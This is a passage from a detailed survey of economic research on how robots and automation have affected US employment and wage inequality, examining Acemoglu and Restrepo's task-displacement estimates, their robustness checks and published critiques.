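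Changing the main parameters within reasonable ranges makes little difference to the national estimates. Using the local estimates for 1990–2014 matters more, reducing the employment loss to 0.15 percentage points and increasing the wage loss to 0.67 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones.

Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, object that such national estimates depend on the details of the model behind them, and propose a statistical alternative. If economists know how much more strongly a shock affects some regions than others, they can look for that pattern in the data over time, infer when the shock occurred, and then measure how the whole economy responded. They tested this on government spending and on stock market wealth. They learned little about the national effect of spending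 from annual data for US states, but found a clear national effect of stock market wealth in quarterly county data. The IFR counts robots only once a year, so the method might not work well for robots either.

### Firms, industries and regions

Studies of individual firms often find that those using robots add jobs. *Automation* (Restrepo 2023) reviews this research. Between 2011 and 2014, French manufacturers that used robots increased employment by 10 percent and value added by 20 percent relative to other firms. Their average wages did not change, and their labor share fell by 4.3 percentage points. Employment also grew by about 10 percent at Spanish and Danish firms that adopted robots.

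Firms that adopt robots can add workers even when the market as a whole loses jobs. Suppose robots take over a tenth of a firm's work and cut its costs by 2 percent, and the firm passes the saving on. If its customers buy 10 percent more for each 1 percent cut in price, output grows 20 percent and the firm needs about 8 percent more workers. It takes most of the added sales from competitors. If all firms in the industry adopt robots, they can take few sales from one another. If total demand then rises only 1 percent for each 1 percent cut in price, output grows 2 percent and employment falls by about 8 percent.

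In French and Spanish data, firms that adopted robots grew at their competitors' expense. These firms may already have been growing faster, as American data suggest, or may have bought robots when demand was high. Growth at a firm also does not protect the people already working there. In Dutch data, workers at firms that began spending heavily on automation lost a total of about 10 percent of a year's income over the next five years, compared with similar workers elsewhere.

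Industry comparisons give another set of results. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) studied robots in the industries of several countries, mostly in Europe, from 1993 to 2007. The table lists their estimates, as Restrepo reports them, alongside those for firms, regions and the nation.

| What the study compares | Employment | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| French manufacturers with and without robots | +10% | no change |
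| Industries with as many robots as car making and industries with none | −20 to −50 log points (could be zero) | +10 log points |
| US regions, per extra robot per thousand workers | −0.39 points | −0.77% |
| The whole United States, per extra robot per thousand workers (model) | −0.2 points | −0.42% |

Pay can rise in an industry while falling in a region, because the lowest-paid workers may leave the industry but stay in the region, as may have happened with Chinese imports. IFR's *The Impact of Robots* (2026) argues that robots have increased labor demand and wages in key sectors. Even if that is true, labor demand and wages may not have risen in the surrounding towns.

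Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, extends the industry evidence to 18 industries in 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019. The study finds that more robots are associated with fewer jobs in routine-intensive activities. This fits the theory, but industry data alone cannot show where the workers went.

The German and American studies both compare regions, so their disagreement has another source. They differ mainly in what happened to jobs outside manufacturing. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that each additional robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs in a German region, close to the American figure of two to three. But total employment in German regions did not fall, because young people entering the labor market found work in business services. Restrepo suggests that robots may have raised productivity more in Germany, and that exposed regions may have gained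 from making and installing them.

Results also differ by period. *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (Chung and Lee, 2023) compares US commuting zones over five-year intervals between 2005 and 2016, and finds that robots reduced employment in the earlier intervals and raised it in the later ones. *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs* (2023), a commentary from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, presents this as evidence that robots do not displace labor on net. But the estimate compares regions, so it too omits effects common to all regions. The later years also include the car industry's recovery from the 2008 crisis, when factories may have been hiring and buying robots at the same time. Telling whether the effect of robots had changed would require evidence from regions where other industries adopted them.

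### Why robots cannot stand in for automation

Robots are too few to explain much of the national rise in wage inequality. In the model, robots added between 1993 and 2007 lowered average wages by 0.42 percent. Even if workers without degrees had lost twice that and graduates nothing, the college premium would have risen by less than 1 log point, compared with about 10 over fourteen years at its average pace after 1979.

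The model has a single wage in each region, so it cannot divide the loss among groups of workers. The regional estimates differ by education and by position in the wage distribution, but they only compare regions, so they do not show how much robots widened the national gap between groups.

Robots also do only some of the work that machines have taken over. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations by how well robots could do them and finds the highest scores in low-paid jobs and jobs that require little education. Software for payroll, orders and filing instead affects office workers in the middle of the wage distribution, most of whom work in industries with hardly any robots.

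Results from broader measures depend heavily on which technologies count as automation. Katja Mann and Lukas Puttmann (2023) counted patents for any technology that works independently, most of which were for computers and communications equipment, and found that employment grew in US regions whose industries had many such patents. Restrepo reports that Federica Coelli and colleagues (2023) counted only patents for technologies that could replace workers in their current tasks, and found that employment fell.

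Firms adopt some robots because of wage policy. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared similar factories on either side of state borders and found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo use European data to try to exclude such purchases from their estimate. But multiplying that estimate by all the robots in the United States attributes part of the effect of minimum wages to robots.

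As in the China study, wage data omit people who stop working. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites research by Di Giacomo and Lerch showing that some workers displaced by robots later receive disability benefits.

In later work on how much of wage inequality comes from automation, Acemoglu and Restrepo combine measures of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery, and compare groups of workers nationwide instead of comparing regions.

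## Task displacement: the estimate of 50 to 70 percent

In a nationwide comparison, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to automation, which they find reduced the relative wages of groups that did routine work in industries that automated quickly. No survey records which tasks each group lost to machines, so they inferred these losses from the industries and jobs in which each group worked in 1980. Most doubts about the estimate concern that inference.

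### Why automation lowers relative wages

The supply-and-demand model does not include the loss of tasks. As Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) point out in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, new technology in that model raises the productivity of skilled workers more than that of other workers. The task model divides production into tasks, and firms give each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *A task-based approach to inequality*, define automation as technology that expands the set of tasks machines can perform.

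If no group of workers can do another group's tasks, the wage of a group changes by

(1/λ) · Y + (1 − 1/λ) · P − (1/λ) · T,

where Y is the growth of the economy's output, P is the growth of the group's own productivity, and T is the share of its tasks that machines take over. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, measures how readily firms use more of one task and less of another when their costs change. Y is the same for every group, so relative wages depend on P and T. The table shows how a 10 percent change in each affects a group's relative wage.

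| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group becomes 10 percent more productive | −10% | 0 | +5% |
| Machines take over 10 percent of its tasks | −20% | −10% | −5% |

When a group becomes more productive, it does more work, and the price of that work falls. If λ is above 1, firms use so much more of the cheaper work that the group's relative wage rises. If λ is below 1, the relative wage falls. Automation leaves the same number of workers with fewer tasks, which lowers their relative wage at any value of λ.

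When skilled workers become more productive, output grows and nobody loses tasks, so other workers' wages rise too. A theory based only on skilled workers' productivity therefore can't easily explain why the real pay of men without high-school diplomas fell. Automation also raises output, but it takes tasks away from some groups of workers, and a group's real wage falls if the percentage of its tasks that it loses is larger than the percentage increase in output.

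Automation can widen wage gaps without much economic growth. Suppose λ is 1.6 and a skilled group earns a fifth of national income. Its relative wage would rise by 10 percent if its productivity rose by about 27 percent, which would add about 5 percent to national productivity. Automating 16 percent of the tasks of another group with the same share of income would lower that group's relative wage by 10 percent. If machines do the tasks 30 percent more cheaply, the automation adds only about 1 percent to national productivity.

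### Measuring lost tasks

Automation always lowers the labor share in this model, so Acemoglu and Restrepo use the fall in an industry's labor share to infer how much of its work machines took over. To divide the loss among groups, they assume that machines can take over only routine tasks, and that every group in an industry loses the same proportion of its routine tasks. The measure is

task displacement = Σ (share of the group's earnings from industry i) × (its relative specialization in routine jobs there) × (percentage fall in industry i's labor share due to automation).

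Relative specialization is the share of the group's pay in the industry that comes from routine jobs, divided by the same share for all the industry's workers.

Suppose an industry's labor share falls 20 percent, from 50 to 40 percent of value added, and routine jobs account for 30 percent of its pay. Machines must have taken over two thirds of the routine tasks, since 20 is two thirds of 30. A group that gets 45 percent of its pay in the industry from routine jobs loses two thirds of that, or 30 percent of its tasks there. The formula gives the same answer, because the group's relative specialization is 45/30, or 1.5, and 1.5 × 20 is 30.

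If the group earns 60 percent of its income in this industry and 40 percent in another, where the labor share fell 5 percent and its relative specialization is 0.5, its task displacement is

0.6 × 1.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 19 percent.

In the main regression, each percentage point of displacement is associated with a wage loss of 1.36 log points. This group would therefore lose about 26 log points relative to a group that lost no tasks.

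The study sorts workers into 500 groups by sex, five levels of schooling, five age bands, five racial or ethnic categories, and whether they were born in the United States. Wages come from the 1980 census and surveys taken between 2014 and 2018. The census also shows where each group worked before most of the automation happened. Labor shares cover 49 industries from 1987 to 2016, and Acemoglu and Restrepo scale the changes up to 36 years to match the wage data. They have no automation data for government, so they assume government workers lost no tasks.

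Acemoglu and Restrepo classify jobs with O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. An occupation's score is the intensity of its routine manual tasks plus that of its routine cognitive tasks, minus the average intensity of all its tasks. The highest-scoring third of occupations count as routine. There is no middle category, so two jobs with nearly the same score are classified differently if they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

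Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate displacement in two ways. The simpler version attributes the entire fall in each industry's labor share to automation. The version they prefer counts only the part that three kinds of technology predict:

- robots, measured by how quickly they spread in the same industries in five European countries;
- specialized software, which companies write themselves or have written for them, as opposed to packaged programs such as Word;
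- dedicated machinery, such as computer-controlled machine tools.

Together these account for 45 percent of the differences among industries in how much the labor share changed. Robots alone account for 18 percent. The industries with the largest predicted falls in the labor share include car making, primary metals, electronics, computer services, plastics and legal services.

### Wage changes across the 500 groups

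The table sorts workers into fifths by how many tasks their groups lost, using the preferred measure.

| | Tasks lost | Real hourly wage, 1980–2016 | Share of people with a job, 1980–2016 | Hourly wage in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least displaced fifth | 4% | +27% | no change | $27.0 |
| Second | 14% | +3% | −2 points | $19.3 |
| Third | 19% | +6% | −1 point | $15.6 |
| Fourth | 23% | −6% | −10 points | $15.9 |
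| Most displaced fifth | 28% | −12% | −18 points | $14.5 |

The most displaced fifth is almost entirely male, and few of its members attended college, while about 88 percent of the least displaced fifth had at least a bachelor's degree. Task displacement and schooling are therefore hard to separate at the extremes, so the evidence for displacement depends heavily on differences among groups with similar schooling.

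Wages in these groups might already have been on different paths before automation displaced their tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked by comparing the same displacement measure with wage growth from 1950 to 1980. The slope for that period was −0.28, compared with −1.65 after 1980, and its standard error of 0.28 means it could easily be zero. Groups that later lost many tasks had shared in the period's general wage growth of about 50 percent.

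Employment changed in the same direction as pay. With controls for education, sex and industry, a 10-point increase in displacement is associated with a 4.4-point fall in the share of a group that has a job. Most of this fall came from people leaving the labor force rather than looking for work. If a shrinking supply of workers had been the main cause, relative wages should have risen as employment fell, so the pattern fits a fall in demand.

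### How the controls change the share

The share that displacement explains depends on what else is in the regression.

| Other variables in the regression | Entire fall in the labor share | Part predicted by technology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 64% |
| Growth of the group's industries | 55% | 55% |
| The above, plus education, sex and manufacturing | 55% | 53% |
| The above, plus changes in the group's hours of work | 72% | 63% |
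| Industries, education, sex, manufacturing and a trend by 1980 wage | 43% | 39% |
| All of the above | 48% | 41% |

The share explained by task displacement rises when the regression includes the supply of labor because many displaced groups shrank. Scarcity should have raised their pay, so displacement must have lowered it by more than their actual wages suggest. The regression with a trend by initial wage allows for the possibility that groups already well paid in 1980 gained for reasons unrelated to displacement, such as skills that schooling doesn't measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this version demanding. Their summary of 50 to 70 percent leaves it out, and including it would widen the range to roughly 40 to 70 percent.

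The regressions also test displacement against the older theory that technology favored educated workers. Without displacement in the regression, education accounts for 55 percent of the wage changes, and college graduates gain 25 log points on high-school graduates. Including displacement reduces education's share to between 8 and 17 percent and the college graduates' gain to between −2 and +3 points. People with postgraduate degrees keep 8 to 15 points of their 42-point gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that technology that simply makes educated workers more productive had a limited role.

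The estimate of 50 to 70 percent depends partly on how the regression attributes variation that more than one cause could explain. A regression with education, sex, industry growth and manufacturing fits 76 percent of the variation in wage changes, and adding displacement raises this to 83 or 84 percent. Displacement adds only 7 or 8 points when it is included last because education could also fit much of the variation that displacement explains.

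The estimate attributes most of the wage changes to task displacement because displacement also predicts wages among groups with the same schooling, with a similar slope. That is a good reason to prefer it to education as an explanation, since a variable for having a degree doesn't show why wages changed. But some of education's effect could be attributed to displacement if education also raised pay through skills that differ by age, sex and origin.

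### Which jobs count as routine

The share also varies with the definition of routine work. The figures below come from the regression that controls for industries, education, sex and manufacturing. The ranges cover both versions of the displacement measure.

| Jobs that machines can take over | Share of wage changes explained |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring third of occupations (main estimate) | 53–55% |
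| Highest-scoring 40 percent | 39–41% |
| Highest-scoring third, without subtracting the average intensity of all tasks | 67–70% |
| Occupations that patents suggest robots could do | 46–49% |
| Occupations that patents suggest software could do | 51–56% |

The two measures based on patents come from the economist Michael Webb, who used the text of patents to rate how suitable each occupation is for each technology. They give similar results without using the O*NET scores, which is reassuring. However, a small change in an arbitrary cutoff, from a third of occupations to 40 percent, lowers the share by about 14 points.

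Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether wages fell among everyone who did routine work, whatever the industry, or among everyone in industries where the labor share fell. When they added a separate variable for each, neither had a clear effect, while the displacement coefficient grew from −1.36 to −1.86 and the share of wage changes it explained rose to 72 percent. Relative wages fell for groups that did routine work in industries that were automating, as the theory predicts.

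This result weakens when Acemoglu and Restrepo run the regressions for only 1980 to 2007, to avoid lasting effects of the Great Recession. With the usual controls, displacement explains 32 to 36 percent of wage changes. With the two separate variables added, it explains only 8 to 13 percent, and the preferred coefficient is −0.24 with a standard error of 0.66. The data for those years are not enough to distinguish automation of routine jobs from a general decline in routine work.

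The assumption that all groups of workers in an industry lose routine tasks at the same rate is harder to check. A car company may have replaced its welders with robots while keeping its payroll clerks, or the reverse. In either case, the formula would assign welders and clerks the same proportional loss. A list of routine jobs from this period also doesn't show which tasks later technology can take over. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect AI to change the list, but use of AI took off only after 2015, so AI hardly affects their data.

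### Why the labor share fell

Labor shares can fall for reasons other than automation. If companies raise prices above costs, profits take a larger part of value added. If unions weaken, workers lose rents, and both their wages and the labor share go down. Lower wages in an industry also directly reduce the part of its value added that goes to workers, so arithmetic alone could create a link between wages and labor shares.

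The arithmetic is probably not the main explanation. If it were, all workers in industries with falling labor shares should have lost ground, but Acemoglu and Restrepo find no such losses among those in non-routine jobs. Falling labor shares in mining and oil could reflect commodity prices, but displacement still explains 52 percent when they leave out commodity-producing industries.

The formula also assumes that changes in wages and machine prices do not affect the labor share, which is true only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 1. With the usual controls, setting the elasticity at 0.8 or 1.2 and adjusting for the price changes has little effect on the estimate.

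Acemoglu and Restrepo then added rival explanations one at a time. They measured each group's exposure to an industry trend by the share of its earnings that came from the affected industries.

| Rival explanation added | Share explained by task displacement |
|---|---|
| Growth of capital relative to output | 53–55% |
| Growth of productivity | 54–55% |
| Chinese import competition | 50–53% |
| Falling union membership | 51–55% |
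| Concentration of sales in large firms | 54–57% |
| Rising markups of prices over costs (three measures) | 52–59% |

None of the competing explanations has a statistically significant effect of its own in this analysis. The result for Chinese imports is consistent with the small effect on the college pay gap in the commuting-zone study. Falling union membership accounts for 16 percent of wage changes in one version of the analysis, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

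These tests assume that each trend affects all of an industry's workers alike. But if unions mainly protected machine operators, their decline would have hurt routine workers in particular, as automation did. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore let each trend have a separate effect on routine jobs. The share of wage changes explained by displacement then rises to between 69 and 86 percent when the trend is the decline of unions, and stays near 50 percent when it is Chinese imports. The share falls to between 29 and 36 percent for growth in capital relative to output, and to between 22 and 29 percent for concentration of sales, which then explains about a quarter of the wage changes.

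The importance of these lower figures depends on what caused the two trends. Robots, software and machinery are themselves capital, so controlling for capital removes part of the effect under study. Concentration may also be partly a result of automation, since French manufacturers that automated expanded by taking business from competitors. But large firms could also have gained market power for other reasons and used it against routine workers, in which case the lower figures are closer to the truth. Industry data cannot show which explanation is right.

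The union measure is also limited because it uses membership by industry from 1984, after the decline of the early 1980s had begun. No control measures the minimum wage directly, although displacement still explains 56 to 63 percent after adding a variable for work in low-paid occupations. ITIF (2021) objects more broadly that wages began to diverge by education in 1981, and points to weaker unions, low-skill immigration and the minimum wage. Those changes did coincide with the divergence, but the timing doesn't explain why pay fell most among groups doing routine work in automating industries.

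Acemoglu and Restrepo also used each technology separately as an instrument for the fall in the labor share. If robots, machinery and software all lower wages by displacing workers, each should give about the same slope.

| Instrument | Slope | Share of wage changes explained |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | −1.22 | 39% |
| Dedicated machinery | −0.83 | 17% |
| Specialized software | −1.46 | 22% |
| All three | −1.23 | 50% |
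| Offshoring | −0.81 | 12% |

The slopes for the three technologies are close enough that chance could account for the differences. When Acemoglu and Restrepo also control separately for routine work and for falling labor shares, the slopes spread out, from −0.08 for machinery to −3.11 for software, with large standard errors. The evidence for the result is much stronger when the three technologies are combined than when each is taken separately.

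Offshoring, measured by imports of parts as in Feenstra and Hanson's work, fits the same framework because a worker in another country can also take over a task. It explains 12 percent of wage changes, and it explains little of the fall in labor shares once the regression includes the three technologies.

### Forty-nine industries and 722 commuting zones

The study has 500 groups but only 49 industry shocks, so ordinary standard errors are too small here as well. The correction that Adão and colleagues developed for shift-share studies raises the standard error of the main coefficient from 0.21 to 0.49 and widens the 95 percent confidence interval from [−1.78, −0.94] to [−2.31, −0.40].

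Task displacement almost certainly lowered relative wages even on this stricter test. But the share of wage changes it explains is proportional to the coefficient, so that share would be roughly 16 percent at one end of the wider interval and 90 percent at the other. The range of 50 to 70 percent covers variation in the estimate between regressions and leaves out this statistical uncertainty.

Regional data provide another test, because the same group did different work in different places. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided workers into 300 groups in nine regions, and into 54 broader groups in the 722 commuting zones. They then controlled for nationwide changes affecting each group to compare, for instance, young men without degrees in one zone with similar young men in another.

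| | Slope from all differences | Slope from differences within the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Nine regions | −1.14 | −0.37 |
| 722 commuting zones | −1.23 | −0.58 |

Both slopes within groups are clearly negative, but they are only a third to a half as large. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect this, because workers can move and regions trade with each other, which spreads the effect of a local loss of tasks across the whole group. If people moved freely, a group's pay would fall equally everywhere and the local comparison would show no effect. But the slopes would also be smaller if something other than automation had lowered these groups' wages throughout the country. So the regional results support an effect of displacement, but they do not confirm its size.

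### Earlier decades, later decades, and men and women

Displacement explains more of the change in wages after 2000 than before. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, which use the entire fall in labor shares and the usual controls, it explains 27 percent of the changes from 1980 to 2000 and 55 percent of those from 2000 to 2016. The slopes are similar, at −1.36 and −1.22. Most of the rise in the college premium came before 2000, when displacement explains less.

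This timing conflicts with a well-known criticism. Mishel (2022) argues in *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression* that automation was always a weak explanation for wage trends since 1979, and that there is no basis for considering it a significant factor since the mid-1990s. EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* makes the same case. The criticism is strongest against the idea that workers simply lack skills, which the task model does not require. It could still apply to the estimate for 2000 to 2016 if labor shares fell because employers gained bargaining power.

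An older objection, from CEPR (2013), a progressive think tank in Washington, is that middle-paying occupations had been losing ground almost continuously since the 1950s, yet wages grew quickly across the board until the 1970s. The 1950–1980 test does not resolve this, because it shows only that the groups displaced later were not already falling behind. If machines were also taking over tasks in the 1950s, something else must have kept the displaced workers' wages growing. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in earlier work that new kinds of tasks for workers have been important, but they did not measure them in this study. They leave the stability of the wage structure before the mid-1970s to future research.

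The estimates for men and women also differ once the regression includes the usual controls. Without controls, each percentage point of displacement is associated with a wage loss of about 1.6 log points for both. With them, the loss is 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, and displacement explains 41 percent of wage changes among men and 112 percent among women. The share for women exceeds 100 percent because other variables in the regression pushed their wages in the opposite direction. The main estimate of −1.36 averages over this difference, so it can be quite inaccurate for a particular group, such as the one in the example that lost 19 percent of its tasks.

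Mishel, ITIF and CEPR base their criticisms on trends and do not re-estimate the regressions. There does not seem to be an independent replication of the 500-group study. The numbers that most weaken the estimate, such as the 8 percent for 1980 to 2007 and the 22 percent with concentration, come from Acemoglu and Restrepo's own appendix.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

The 50 to 70 percent is a share of the differences in wage growth among the 500 groups, and some of those differences reduced inequality. Women's wages rose 17 log points relative to those of men with similar schooling and industries. Displacement accounts for 4 to 7 of those points, because machines replaced more of men's work than women's. The estimate includes automation's contribution to this narrowing as well as its contribution to the widening gap between graduates and others.

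The 50 to 70 percent estimate, like any regression share, does not measure changes in the average wage. It also leaves out ripple effects, which reduce automation's share to just under half in the full model.

The estimate also leaves out inequality within groups. The data contain one average wage for each group, such as US-born white women aged 36 to 45 with some college. If automation lowered the pay of half of these women by 20 log points and raised the pay of the other half by the same amount, the group's average would stay about the same and the study would show no effect. CEPR reported that differences between occupations explained a smaller share of overall wage inequality in the 2000s than in earlier periods, so this method may miss a large part of the spread in pay.

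## Task displacement with ripple effects, lost rents and new tasks

The regressions behind the 50 to 70 percent estimate leave out ripple effects, the shifts in spending between industries that automation causes, and the general gain from cheaper production, which is part of the missing intercept. Acemoglu and Restrepo added these effects with a general equilibrium model in the last part of their 2022 paper. Later work added worker rents and new kinds of tasks.

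### The propagation matrix

Suppose machines take over a tenth of machinists' tasks. If machinists could do no other work, and λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, their relative wage would fall by 20 percent. But some machinists will look for work as truck drivers, which lowers drivers' pay and limits the fall in machinists' pay.

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe this process with a propagation matrix, a table with a row and a column for every group. Its entry θ(g, h) measures how strongly a change in demand for group h's work affects the wage of group g. The wage of group g changes by

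Σ θ(g, h) · (1/λ) · [Y + S(h) − T(h)],

where the sum covers all groups h. Y is the growth of output, S(h) is the change in demand for group h as spending moves between industries, and T(h) is the share of its tasks that machines take over.

If θ is 0.6 within each group and 0.3 between machinists and drivers, the lost tasks lower machinists' wages by 12 percent and drivers' wages by 6 percent. The wage gap between them widens by 6 points instead of 20. The entries in a row add up to less than 1 because some tasks also shift back from machines to workers when labor becomes cheaper.

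A matrix for 500 groups has 250,000 entries, too many to estimate from 500 wage changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore assumed that two groups compete more when they have similar occupations, industries, or education and age. That left only four numbers to estimate: the effect of a group's own task losses and the weight of each kind of similarity. If the wages of groups that resemble displaced groups also fell behind, the weights must be large. They found that a group's wage falls by about 9 percent when it loses 10 percent of its tasks. If every other group also lost 10 percent, competition from them would lower that wage by almost 10 percent more. Similarity of occupation contributes the most to this competition.

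The estimate relies on the strong assumption that other causes of wage changes were unrelated to the task losses of a group or of similar groups. Men in similar factory jobs faced the same import competition and decline of unions, so the matrix could include shared wage losses from those causes as ripple effects.

### Results of the 2022 model

Acemoglu and Restrepo add the effects of automation one at a time. Growth in output raises every group's wage by more than 40 percent but explains none of the differences between groups. Shifts between industries explain about 6 percent of the changes in the wage structure. Adding the direct loss of tasks raises the explained share to 94 percent, and adding ripple effects lowers it to 47 percent.

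The 94 percent applies to a hypothetical economy in which displaced workers cannot compete for other work. It depends heavily on λ, which Acemoglu and Restrepo set at 0.5 based on another study. The share before ripple effects would be 143 percent if λ were 0.3 and 70 percent if it were 0.7. At 0.5, each percentage point of lost tasks lowers the wage by 2 percent. A simple regression on actual wages, which already include ripple effects, gives about 1.5 percent.

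Ripple effects reduce some groups' losses from automation and leave others worse off. Before accounting for them, automation lowers the real wages of white men aged 26 to 35 with only a high-school diploma by 13.3 percent. After accounting for them, the loss is 5.5 percent. For Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 without a high-school diploma, ripple effects turn a gain of 2.6 percent into a loss of 3.3 percent.

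In the full model, automation raises the college premium by 21 points, about 80 percent of its actual rise. It lowers real wages for 131 groups, which made up 42 percent of the population in 1980. Real wages for men without high-school diplomas fall 8.8 percent (8.4 percent in the paper's detailed results), close to the actual drop of 8.2 percent.

The model fits women without diplomas much less well. It implies that their real wages fell by 2 to 3 percent, but those wages rose by 11 percent, so something other than automation must have raised them considerably. If the same factor also raised men's wages, another must have offset that increase, and the close match for men would be partly luck.

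The model also misses much of the pay growth at the top. It produces a 22-point rise in the premium for postgraduate degrees, compared with an actual rise of 40 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that new technologies may have made these workers more productive, or that some professions now reward a few people very highly, neither of which the model includes.

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, rises by only 3.4 percent over the whole period, compared with an actual 35 percent. The rise is small because machines took over tasks worth about 10 percent of GDP and did them about 30 percent more cheaply, which saves about 3 percent of GDP. GDP grows more, by 21 percent, because firms build more machines, but average real wages rise by only 5 percent.

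Most productivity growth must therefore have come from other technologies. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer that these had small effects on inequality, except possibly at the top. Their estimate does not fully support this inference, because it leaves about half of the changes in the wage structure unexplained.

### Which inputs matter

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the matrix but took several other inputs from earlier research. They took the 30 percent cost saving from studies of industrial robots and applied it to software and machinery too, because they had no comparable data for those. They set the elasticity of substitution between the products of different industries at 0.2 and the elasticity between labor and capital at 1. The table shows how the results change when they vary one input at a time.

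| Input changed | Share of wage changes explained | Real wage of men without a diploma | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 47% | −8.4% | +3.4% |
| λ = 0.3 | 44% | −7.7% | +3.4% |
| λ = 0.7 | 50% | −9.2% | +3.4% |
| Cost saving of 50 percent | 45% | −4.8% | +5.7% |
| Elasticity between labor and capital of 0.8 | 39% | −5.6% | +3.9% |
| Elasticity between labor and capital of 1.2 | 54% | −11.1% | +3.0% |

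λ matters little for the final share because the wage data determine θ divided by λ, so a different λ mostly changes the estimate of θ. The cost saving hardly affects relative wages but has a large effect on real ones. Claims about how much automation lowered anyone's real pay therefore depend on a figure borrowed from robots.

None of these checks changes which jobs count as routine, so the 47 percent is still uncertain because the measure of lost tasks depends on that classification. The measure's wide confidence interval, which comes from having only 49 industries, adds to the uncertainty. The model's formulas are also exact only for small changes, so they are approximate for the most displaced fifth of workers, who lost 28 percent of their tasks.

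### Why firms automate well-paid jobs

The 2022 model assumes that a job pays what the worker could earn elsewhere. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), Acemoglu and Restrepo dropped this assumption. Some jobs pay more than that, and the excess is called a rent. Rents can arise because workers bargained for higher pay or because an employer pays extra to encourage effort. Employers have the strongest incentive to automate these jobs.

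A welder earns $30 an hour and could earn $24 elsewhere. A robot that does the same work for $27 saves the employer $3 an hour. But the welder loses $6, and the $27 spent on the robot frees a worker who produces only $24 in the next job. Profits rise, but total output, net of the cost of the robot, falls. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, an MIT News article, quotes Acemoglu as saying, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." If the job had paid $24, the employer would not have bought the robot.

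If firms do target rents, automation should hurt the better-paid members of a group most. The lowest-paid members presumably earn no rents, so they lose only what the whole group loses from weaker demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared wage changes at each percentile within the 500 groups. For every 10 points of task displacement, wages fell by about 16 percent between the 5th and 40th percentiles. Losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where most estimates were 25 to 30 percent. The loss at the 99th percentile was about the same as at the bottom, as one would expect if machines could not do some of the best-paid jobs.

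They also measured rents directly and checked whether displaced groups moved out of the jobs that paid rents. They used three measures: pay differences across industries and occupations among similar people, the pay laid-off workers lose when they find a new job, and quit rates, since people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere.

| Evidence | Implied rent in automated jobs |
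|---|---|
| Larger losses among better-paid members of a group | 37% |
| The same, after adjusting for job quality | 28% |
| Pay differences between industries and occupations | 39% |
| Pay that laid-off workers lost | 20% |
| Quits to another job | 28% |
| Quits into unemployment | 45% |

Their central estimate is 35 percent, so the typical automated job paid about 35 percent more than its worker's alternative.

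High pay can also compensate for unpleasant work or reward a scarce skill. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey of working conditions to remove differences in job quality, which lowered the estimates only modestly. Skill is harder to rule out. The figures for laid-off workers account for it best, because they compare the same person's pay before and after the layoff, and they give the lowest estimate. But even these figures may include pay for skills that were useful only in the old job. If the welder's extra $6 paid for such a skill, automation could still lower the welder's wage, but the employer's saving would be a real gain in efficiency. Whether the extra pay rewards skill therefore matters more for the productivity estimate than for the estimate of wage inequality.

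### The 52 percent estimate

Accounting for rents changes the calculation of automation's effect in two ways. First, part of the fall in an industry's labor share reflects lost rents, so the same fall implies fewer lost tasks. Second, lost rents do not spread to other groups. A welder who loses a rent does not become cheaper to hire in ordinary jobs, so the loss creates no additional competition for other workers, and the displaced group bears all of it.

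In the new model, lost tasks and shifts between industries explain 63 percent of wage changes between groups. Ripple effects reduce this to 42 percent, and lost rents raise it to 52 percent. The 42 percent is lower than the 2022 estimate because the earlier model counted some lost rents as lost tasks.

Lost rents matter most for the estimates of real wages. Including them increases the estimated wage loss from automation for men without college degrees from 2.4 percent to 8.0 percent, compared with an actual fall of 6.5 percent. For women without degrees, it turns an estimated gain of 2.4 percent into a loss of 2.2 percent. Their wages actually rose by 10.6 percent, which the new model, like the old one, does not explain.

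The 52 percent covers only wage differences between groups, although Dizikes describes it as a share of the growth in income inequality. Within the groups it displaces, automation narrows wage gaps by removing many of the better-paid jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this helps explain why inequality among workers without degrees stopped growing in the 1990s and later fell, while inequality among graduates kept rising. Automation's share of the rise in overall wage inequality is therefore probably smaller than 52 percent.

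An earlier study by John Bound and George Johnson (1992) also linked lost rents to wider wage inequality. It divided the wage changes of 1979 to 1988 among technology, the supply of workers and industry rents. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, it attributed 10 to 20 percent of the changes between groups to lost rents. That figure covers rents lost for any reason, while the 10 points in the newer model come from automation alone. If both are right, automation caused at least half of the lost rents, though the two studies cover different years. Direct measures of rents give a similar result, with automation explaining 33 to 68 percent of the differences in how far groups moved out of high-rent jobs. Borjas and Ramey estimated that trade raised the college premium by 1.3 to 2.6 log points between 1976 and 1990, and that lost rents made up 15 to 33 percent of the rise.

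### How lost rents offset the productivity gain

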